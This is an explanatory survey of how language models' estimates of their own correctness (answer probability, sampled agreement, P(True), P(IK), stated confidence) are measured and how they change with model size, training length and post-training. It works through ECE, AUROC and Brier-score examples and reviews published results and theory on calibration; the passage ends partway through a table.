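# How language models' prediction of their own correctness changes with scale and post-training

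## What does it mean for a language model to predict its own correctness?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, it draws one token after another from those probabilities. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. Anyone relying on the model would therefore want it to also estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

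Researchers want to know how good a model's estimates of its own correctness are, whether they improve as models grow, and how they change during post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Published results often seem to contradict one another, partly because "confidence" can mean at least five different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five measures of confidence

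*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in one of its prompts. If a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson", what is its confidence in that answer?

One candidate is the *answer probability*, the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer. This works best in multiple choice. If the prompt lists Adams, Jefferson and Monroe as options A, B and C, then the probability of the token "B", say 0.8, is the confidence in Jefferson. Kadavath and colleagues found that the format matters: calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the whole option instead of its letter. Free text is messier still. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its $T$ tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration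 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower products of token probabilities whether or not they are true, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The model still splits probability among "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson", although they are the same answer.

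*Sampled agreement* avoids this problem by drawing several answers and measuring how many share the same meaning. For example, the prompt from Kadavath and colleagues lists five "brainstormed" answers to the question: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, Jefferson, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. Three of the five mean Thomas Jefferson, although one gives only his surname, so the agreement is 0.6. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this semantic confidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They use a second language model to reduce each sampled answer to a short standard form, then take the share of answers in the largest matching group as the confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did much the same with ten samples per question, because many commercial models hid their token probabilities. They called the result "label probability",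 but it is sampled agreement, not the answer probability described above.

For *P(True)*, the prompt shows the question together with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". Some probability always leaks to other tokens, so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) normalizes it:

$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”}) + P(\text{“False”})}$$

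The proposed answer can be the model's own or somebody else's. A good P(True) is close to 1 for Thomas Jefferson and close to 0 for James Monroe.

*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output (a "value head") to the model, sampled 30 answers to each training question, and trained the head to predict the fraction that were correct. If 20 of the 30 answers are correct, the target is about 0.67.

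P(True) and P(IK) are easy to confuse. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, Jefferson, in 60% of its samples. The ideal P(True) for any one sample is either 1 or 0, because that answer is either right or wrong, while the ideal P(IK) is 0.6. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction and proves that the expected squared errors against the two targets differ by exactly the variance of correctness from one sample to the next. Here that variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so even a perfect P(IK) looks mediocre when scored against single answers.

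If a question is about American presidents, P(True) is strictly speaking a judgement about the presidents, and the model need not use any information about itself to make it. P(IK) is about the model, though Kadavath and colleagues concede that the head trained to predict it might only learn how hard questions are in general.

The remaining option is to ask the model for its *stated confidence*, a number or phrase that it writes out, such as "0.9" or "almost certain". Tian and colleagues tried asking for the answer and number in one reply, for the number in a second turn, and for a choice from a list of phrases. Researchers must choose how to convert phrases into numbers. Tian and colleagues took one conversion from a survey of 123 people. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instead spaced seven phrases evenly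 from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. A different conversion changes the measured calibration even if the model's replies stay the same.

The five measures also differ in what a researcher needs in order to obtain them:

| Measure | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Yes | No | No |
| Sampled agreement | No | Yes | No |
| P(True) | Yes, for "True" and "False" | Only as a substitute for missing probabilities | No |
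| P(IK) | No, but needs the model's weights | Yes, to make the training labels | Yes |
| Stated confidence | No | No | No |

Most users see only a chatbot's text, including any stated confidence, hedges or refusals. Answer probabilities matter more to researchers and to software with access to the model's internals.

### The stages of training

Most models that people use have gone through several rounds of training, and each round rewards something different.

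Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model receives ordinary text, and its loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The result is called a pretrained model or base model, and any later training is called post-training.

Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to example requests and responses, so it rewards imitation of the examples. (Many papers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.)

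Preference training rewards responses that people, or a model trained on people's choices, prefer to the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, set it out, the model $\pi$ maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

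Here KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives the model a reward when a checker verifies its answer and nothing otherwise. It suits mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer.

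The training stages differ enormously in size. Olmo 3 is an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put its initial pretraining at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 2.3 million examples in instruction tuning, 200,000 preference pairs, and 105,000 prompts in the final reinforcement learning. The order of the stages is a convention, and some Olmo 3 variants go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. Base models are also no longer always trained only on ordinary text. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in "midtraining", the second of the three stages of base training, so comparing the model before and after post-training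 doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of post-training.

None of these standard objectives contains a term for the model's confidence in its own answers, so any calibration a model has after training on them is a by-product.

### Calibration and discrimination

To evaluate a measure of confidence, we need to know the confidence assigned to each answer and whether the answer was right. Checking the answer is simple in multiple choice, but in free text it can take another language model to decide whether "Jefferson" matches the reference answer.

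A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single answer. A model is *overconfident* where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and *underconfident* where its confidence is lower.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

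$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. Accuracy in that bin is therefore 0.75, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 24 are right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

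If all 100 confidences are replaced with 0.69, the model still has 69 right answers, but they now share a single bin with the wrong ones, and the gap in that bin is zero. ECE falls from 0.09 to 0, even though the confidences are now useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues likewise object that ECE "completely fails" to capture discriminative power, and that a coin-flipper who always reports 50% on yes-or-no questions scores perfectly.

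*Discrimination* is the missing property, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Only the order of the confidences counts.

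The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true probability, and for that reason some researchers have used it as a reward in training. The same 100 answers, with three different sets of confidences, give these scores:

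| Confidences | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for all 100 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

The first model's confidence does distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but only weakly. Someone with time to check only 40 answers would catch 16 of the 31 errors by checking the 40 with the lower confidence, against about 12 by choosing at random. Yet the model's Brier score is slightly worse than that of the constant 0.69, because its overconfidence raises the score by more than its discrimination lowers it. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 fixes the calibration, leaves the AUROC unchanged, and gives the best Brier score of the three. So a poor Brier score alone does not show whether a model lacks information about its correctness or has that information but expresses it on the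 wrong scale.

ECE values from different papers may not be directly comparable, even when the formula is the same. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and, for ECE, score only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense use ten bins of equal width and score the confidence in all four options. The measure of confidence matters at least as much, so whether a model is calibrated depends on which measure is used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.057 for answer probability, 0.027 for P(True), 0.173 for a stated percentage and 0.275 for stated phrases.

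### A model that always reports the same confidence

The constant 0.69 in the table was made up, but some real models do state nearly the same confidence for most of their answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

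Suppose a model reports the same confidence $c$ for every answer and its accuracy is $a$. All its answers fall into one bin, which has weight 1, average confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = |a - c|$$

Suppose a small model and a larger one both report a confidence of $c = 0.95$ for every answer. The small model answers half the questions correctly and has an ECE of 0.45. The larger one answers 80% correctly and has an ECE of 0.15. By this measure the larger model is much better calibrated, but only because it makes fewer errors. It is no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors, since both models have an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score has the same problem, as it falls from about 0.45 to 0.18.

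If both models always reported 0.6, the same rise in accuracy would instead increase ECE from 0.1 to 0.2. But most complaints about assistants are about overconfidence, so ECE is usually biased in favour of the more accurate model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive this constant-confidence result and then look for its effect in real models. Across 40 comparisons, each between two models on one dataset, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so models with a bigger lead in accuracy tended to have a bigger apparent lead in calibration. The correlation doesn't show how much of the lead in calibration comes from accuracy alone, since more accurate models might also be better at judging their own answers. When accuracy rises, as it generally does with model size, a falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that self-assessment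 has improved. Separating better self-assessment from higher accuracy requires the AUROC as well, or a comparison on answers where the models are equally accurate.

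## Do larger pretrained models judge their own answers better?

Larger pretrained models judge answers better in most published comparisons, although calibration has improved with size less regularly than the first results suggested. Most of those first results come from Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested four of the company's language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each was pretrained on 850 billion tokens, and apart from one quick experiment with RLHF, the study covered only pretrained models.

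The multiple-choice questions came from BIG-bench (a large collection of tasks from many research groups), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). On other tasks, the model wrote its own answer: trivia (TriviaQA), missing words in passages (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python programming (HumanEval and GitHub). The researchers mostly used answer probability for the multiple-choice questions, and P(True) and P(IK) for the tasks with written answers. Larger models did better on all three measures, but the evidence is stronger for some measures than for others.

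### Choosing among given options

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, on BIG-bench and other tasks, when questions had lettered options and a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to a letter. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which is hard for language models, and on TruthfulQA, which is somewhat adversarial.

Calibration also improved when the prompt contained five solved questions from the same test (a "five-shot" or, more loosely, "few-shot" prompt) instead of none ("zero-shot"). He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, give a good explanation of why. A pretrained model continues text, and a question can continue in many ways other than with a letter. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ therefore has two factors, where $F$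 is the event that the response starts directly with a choice:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Suppose a model would pick B with probability 0.9 if it had to pick a letter, but starts its answer with a letter only 60% of the time. The measured probability of "B" is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the model looks underconfident even though its choice among the options may be perfectly calibrated. Solved examples push $p(F \mid x)$, the probability of starting with a letter, towards 1 and mostly leave the probabilities of the options given a letter unchanged.

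He and colleagues saw this pattern in pretrained Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU without examples, the models gave the answer letters little total probability and were underconfident. Five examples largely removed the underconfidence. It was also milder when the options had the form "(A)", because part of the uncertainty about format then fell on the opening parenthesis instead of the letter. Averaged over seven tasks, calibration was best for large models with examples, as Kadavath and colleagues also found. But large models also had the widest gap between zero-shot and five-shot calibration. So a zero-shot comparison of model sizes partly measures how readily each model answers with a letter, which has little to do with self-assessment.

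Good calibration on lettered options is also limited evidence that a model can judge its own answers, because the model only has to compare the options and can do that without knowing whether the best one is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and increasing the number of examples in the prompt to 20 didn't help.

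Models were better calibrated when they judged one answer at a time. The researchers took the correct option and one random wrong option from each question and asked separately whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this version of BIG-bench, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Calibration again improved with size. It isn't obvious why the same model should be so much better at judging whether one answer is false than whether all of them are. The difficulty may have come from the unfamiliar option rather than the underlying judgement.

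Some or all of the improvement with size could come from higher accuracy, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for the individual BIG-bench tasks and found no noticeable correlation. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because tasks differ in many other ways and the plot doesn't show what happens to ECE on one task as a model gets more accurate. It would help to measure discrimination, which is how well the answer probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. But as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Kadavath and colleagues studied only the calibration of these probabilities.

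Before the work on Anthropic's models, the BIG-bench paper *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed calibration for a wide range of models. Kadavath and colleagues credit it with showing that calibration improves with model size. The two results come from overlapping sets of questions, so they are better evidence that the trend holds across models than across subjects.

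### Judging answers that the model wrote

For free answers, the researchers asked each model for the P(True) of answers it had written itself, in three versions. The basic version used a fixed prompt with six solved examples. The second also showed the model five of its own sampled answers to the same question for comparison. The third combined the five samples with 20 solved examples from the task being tested.

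They measured performance with the Brier score and the AUROC of P(True). They also compared the accuracy of all sampled answers with the accuracy of only those to which the model had given a P(True) above 0.5. If P(True) is informative, the second accuracy should be higher.

Kadavath and colleagues found that keeping only the answers a model judged correct raised accuracy, by a wide margin for the 52-billion-parameter model. In almost all cases, larger models judged their own answers better and gained more accuracy from this filtering. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

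The growing gain is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it answers 10% of questions correctly, then 31% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of 21 points. If it answers 30% correctly and is exactly as good at sorting its answers as before, then 63% of the accepted ones are right, and the gain is 33 points. So the gain can grow with accuracy alone. (At high accuracy the effect reverses, because there are few errors left to remove.)

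Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem by having models of every size judge answers from models of every other size. When several models judge the same answers, the share of right answers is the same for all of them, so differences in AUROC can only come from the judging. Larger models were better judges. Answers from smaller models were also easier to judge, whichever model did the judging, presumably because their mistakes are cruder. A model's own answers therefore get harder to judge as the model grows, but larger models still had better AUROC on their own answers.

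This is probably the study's best evidence that judgement improves with model size, though the larger models may simply know more facts, which helps them mark any answers, not just their own.

Absolute performance depended heavily on the prompt. Without solved examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. The largest model still gave visibly higher values to right answers than to wrong ones, but it gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 0.5. Using 20 solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, since the model already mostly ranked right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own samples improved its judgement of short answers more than its judgement of programs and worked mathematics.

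Some of the size trends in the Brier score look bad because the score depends on how often a model is right, as well as on how well it judges its answers. Small models fail at almost every programming problem. A model that solves 2% of the problems and always reports a P(True) of 0 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.02. A larger model that solves half of them would score 0.25 if it always reported 0.5, because its successes are much harder to predict. On HumanEval, GSM8K and arithmetic, the Brier score therefore doesn't fall with size as one might expect, and small models can look well calibrated by making a trivial prediction. AUROC is more useful on these tasks, since a model that always reports 0 gets an AUROC of only 0.5.

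One measure really did get worse with size. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is low when a model keeps writing the same thing and high when its answers vary:

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[-\log p(A \mid Q)\right]$$

Agreement among a model's sampled answers was expected to show whether it knows the answer, because a model that knows would repeat the answer and one that doesn't would make up something new each time. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this measure fell as models grew. Larger models could write many different correct programs for the same problem, so varied answers no longer indicated that the model didn't know. Grouping answers by meaning is supposed to remove this variety, but Nakkiran and colleagues also found no improvement with size in the calibration of sampled agreement.

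### Predicting success before answering

For P(IK), the researchers took their training questions from TriviaQA and put ten solved questions in the prompt so that the 30 sampled answers had the right form. Every question then went into the training set 30 times, labelled "I know" once for each right answer and "I don't know" once for each wrong one. They trained the added value head, along with the whole model beneath it, on the cross-entropy loss. If $q$ is the fraction of right answers and $p$ is the predicted P(IK), the average loss for one question is

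$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = q$, so P(IK) training, unlike ordinary pretraining, directly rewards a model for calibrated predictions about its own success. Such training should produce good calibration on new trivia questions. It did in the larger models, but the smallest ones had a higher calibration error.

Performance on tasks outside the training set is more interesting. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia only and tested it on arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. AUROC generally increased with model size on all three, and calibration tended to improve as well. They ran GSM8K only on the largest model, because it was too hard for the others, so it provides no size trend. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model, including a second version that they trained on all the listed tasks except GSM8K:

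| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that P(IK) can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the arithmetic questions that the model could answer from the others very well (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC a little and cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. On Lambada, the trivia-trained version gave low values to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by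 always reporting 0.5. So even at the largest size, P(IK) values were unreliable on new kinds of questions.

There is also the suspicion that P(IK) only tracks how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and different pretraining data, called A and B, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right:

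| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher values to the same set of questions. But the differences were around 6 points, and a model that predicted its own correctness well should show a far larger difference on questions selected this way. In a follow-up, each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than A did (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863 for both). Most of what P(IK) learned seems to have been general difficulty, with a small part specific to the model. Both models were the same size, so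 the experiment can't show whether the model-specific part grows with scale.

P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It gave 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although its P(IK) training had never included such articles. Good hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), and misleading hints raised it by less.

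*No Answer Needed* (2025) later made the same prediction with a simpler method. The method uses a model's internal activations after the question and before any answer, and looks for a direction that separates questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. This direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, so the model doesn't need retraining. Larger models needed fewer labelled questions before the predictor stabilized, which suggests that the information is easier to extract from them. A direction learned from trivia did not predict success on GSM8K for any of the models, so Kadavath and colleagues' weak result there (an AUROC of 0.624 after training on trivia) probably wasn't specific to their setup.

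### Parameter count and training length in open models

Nearly all the size trends in the Anthropic study appear only as lines in charts, so there is no published number for, say, the drop in ECE between 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four models also belong to one series, and Plaut and colleagues object that this amounts to "a sample size of one" for generalizing to other models.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the calibration of Pythia, a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to size. The three tasks were predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage (a test of factual memory), and answering MMLU questions with five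 solved examples in the prompt.

On ordinary text, which the models were trained to predict, even the 70-million-parameter model was well calibrated. Every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, and size made little difference. Size mattered more for the names, where larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

On MMLU, all eight Pythia models were only slightly better than random guessing, with accuracy near 25%, yet ECE fell steadily with size. Since accuracy barely changed, ECE fell because confidence moved into a lower and narrower range as the models grew. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models "are more aware of their own capability". That may be too generous, since a model that always gave the four letters equal probability would also have an ECE near zero here. The larger models were less overconfident on questions they couldn't answer, which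 is a real improvement, but ECE doesn't measure whether they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Calibration also improved with every increase in size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, though FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned and so adds little evidence about pretrained models. The original LLaMA models had outliers, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than size may influence the trend.

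To study training length, they took the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and tested saved copies from step 256 to the end of training at step 143,000. Longer training helped overall, though the timing depended on the task:

- On ordinary text, ECE fell early and then stayed low, while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it is any good.
- On names, copies from before step 1,000 were hopeless, with almost no correct predictions at any level of confidence. Both accuracy and calibration improved a lot after that.
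- On MMLU, accuracy barely moved and calibration kept improving until the final copy, where ECE rose again.

Zhu and colleagues wonder whether the rise at the end is a sign of overfitting, but there are no later copies of the model to test this. The finding that longer training improves calibration on MMLU is less secure than the finding about parameter count, because it comes from one model size and the trend reverses late in training.

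### The size trend in newer models

The 2022 and 2023 models are small or weak by present standards, and many of them could barely do the tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide figures for more capable pretrained models, with two sizes from each of three families, all on MMLU:

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | ECE, answer probability | Brier, answer probability | ECE, P(True) | Brier, P(True) |
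|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

For answer probability, ECE hardly improves with size in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and it gets worse in Gemma 3. This only weakly contradicts the older results, because the small models here are already fairly well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.04 to 0.07, and have little room to improve. But the larger Gemma 3 pretrained model is worse calibrated than the smaller one despite being much more accurate, so the improvement with size that held "in almost all cases" in the Anthropic series is at best a tendency.

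The Brier score of the answer probability improves in every model family. Higher accuracy alone would improve it to some degree, so the improvement is weak evidence that larger models judge their own answers better.

The P(True) columns allow a fairer comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, one at a time, so exactly one in four of the proposed answers was right for every model. A model that always reported 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The small Gemma model has the lowest P(True) ECE of the six, 0.021, but this is of almost no use, because its Brier score of 0.188 is about what it would have got by reporting 0.25 every time.

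With the share of right answers fixed, the P(True) Brier score still improves with size in all three families. The improvement is large in Llama 3.1, where the small model did slightly worse than a constant 0.25 and the large one did far better, moderate in Qwen3, and very small in Gemma 3. Three pairs of models is a small sample, but the results agree with the Anthropic experiment in which larger models judged the same answers better. However, people wrote the MMLU options, and Kadavath and colleagues saw several signs that models find their own answers harder to judge than somebody else's, so the gains on free-form answers may well be smaller.

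## Why are pretrained models calibrated, and does that depend on their size?

The usual explanation for why a pretrained model's confidence matches its accuracy, even though nothing in pretraining marks answers as right or wrong, is that pretraining rewards good prediction of text and a miscalibrated model predicts text worse than it could. This explanation doesn't involve model size, so the size trend on multiple-choice questions is somewhat puzzling.

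### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, and suppose that the favourite is right for only 60% of them. If the training text contains such questions with correct answers, the part of the average loss that depends on the model's confidence $c$ is

$$-0.6\log c - 0.4\log(1-c)$$

With natural logarithms, this is 0.696 at $c = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $c = 0.6$. So the model could reduce its loss by 0.023 per question by lowering its confidence to 0.6 and sharing the difference among the other answers in proportion to their existing probabilities. It can do this without distinguishing the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right, because it lowers its confidence on all of them.

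Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. But this only guarantees that a better-calibrated model would have a lower loss. Whether training finds that model depends on which changes are easy for a language model to learn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple version of the argument for whole strings of text. Let $\hat{p}$ be the model's distribution over plausible strings and $p$ the distribution of the training text. They define $A$ as the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above a threshold (one divided by the number of plausible strings that contain an error), and compare how much probability the two distributions put on this set:

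$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Now multiply the model's probability for every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(A)\big)$$

The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some other value of $s$ gives a lower loss. For example, if $A$ has probability 0.7 under the model and 0.6 in the training text, the best factor is about 0.64, which lowers the model's probability to 0.6. Kalai and colleagues conclude that training should leave $\delta$ small in any class of models powerful enough to approximate this rescaling.

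A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, while ECE covers all levels of confidence, and a model that gives every string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything. It also compares the model with its training text and not with the truth. (For the purposes of their proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors.)

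They use $\delta$ to show that a calibrated pretrained model has to make some things up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be a poor model of the text, with a large $\delta$. So calibration doesn't imply that a model will answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. When asked for a birthday it couldn't have learned, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates and then draws one of them, so the reader sees a date but not how uncertain it was.

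### From exact strings to meanings

People usually care about what an answer means and not about its exact wording. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, extend the argument to meanings with what they call a collapsing function, $B$, which assigns every possible response to a class. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go into one class and "Rome" into another. The model's probability for class $k$ is the total probability of all the responses in it:

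$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's confidence $c$ is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. With unlimited samples, sampled agreement would equal $c$. The model is calibrated when $c$ matches how often that class is correct.

Next, consider ways to adjust the model. Choose any rule $\tau$ that turns a level of confidence into a number between −1 and 1. For each question, multiply the probability of every response in the most likely class by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and rescale. One such rule would lower confidence wherever it is 0.7 and leave it alone everywhere else. The model is *locally loss-optimal* if no rule of this kind reduces its average loss $\ell$:

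$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, p_x)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, p_x \star w_\tau)\big] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

Here $y$ is the reference answer, $p_x$ is the model's distribution over responses to the question $x$, and $p_x \star w_\tau$ is the same distribution after the adjustment. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. This holds for any model, collapsing function and set of questions.

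The reason is much the same as in the rescaling argument. Let $z$ be 1 if the most likely class is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one applies a small amount of the adjustment $\tau$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - z)\big]$$

Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Then a rule that acts only at 0.7 makes this expression nonzero, and applying the rule in the right direction lowers the loss. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, the expression is zero for every rule, and because the loss is convex, larger adjustments don't lower it either. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have a slope for each level of confidence and group the strings by meaning, whereas Kalai and colleagues have one slope for one set of strings. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly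 when it is close to locally loss-optimal.

### What the model has to predict about itself

The theorem applies to any model, including an untrained one, and doesn't show that real models are locally loss-optimal. To get from pretraining to calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps, which they have only partly proved:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal | Proved |
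| Pretraining finds any adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
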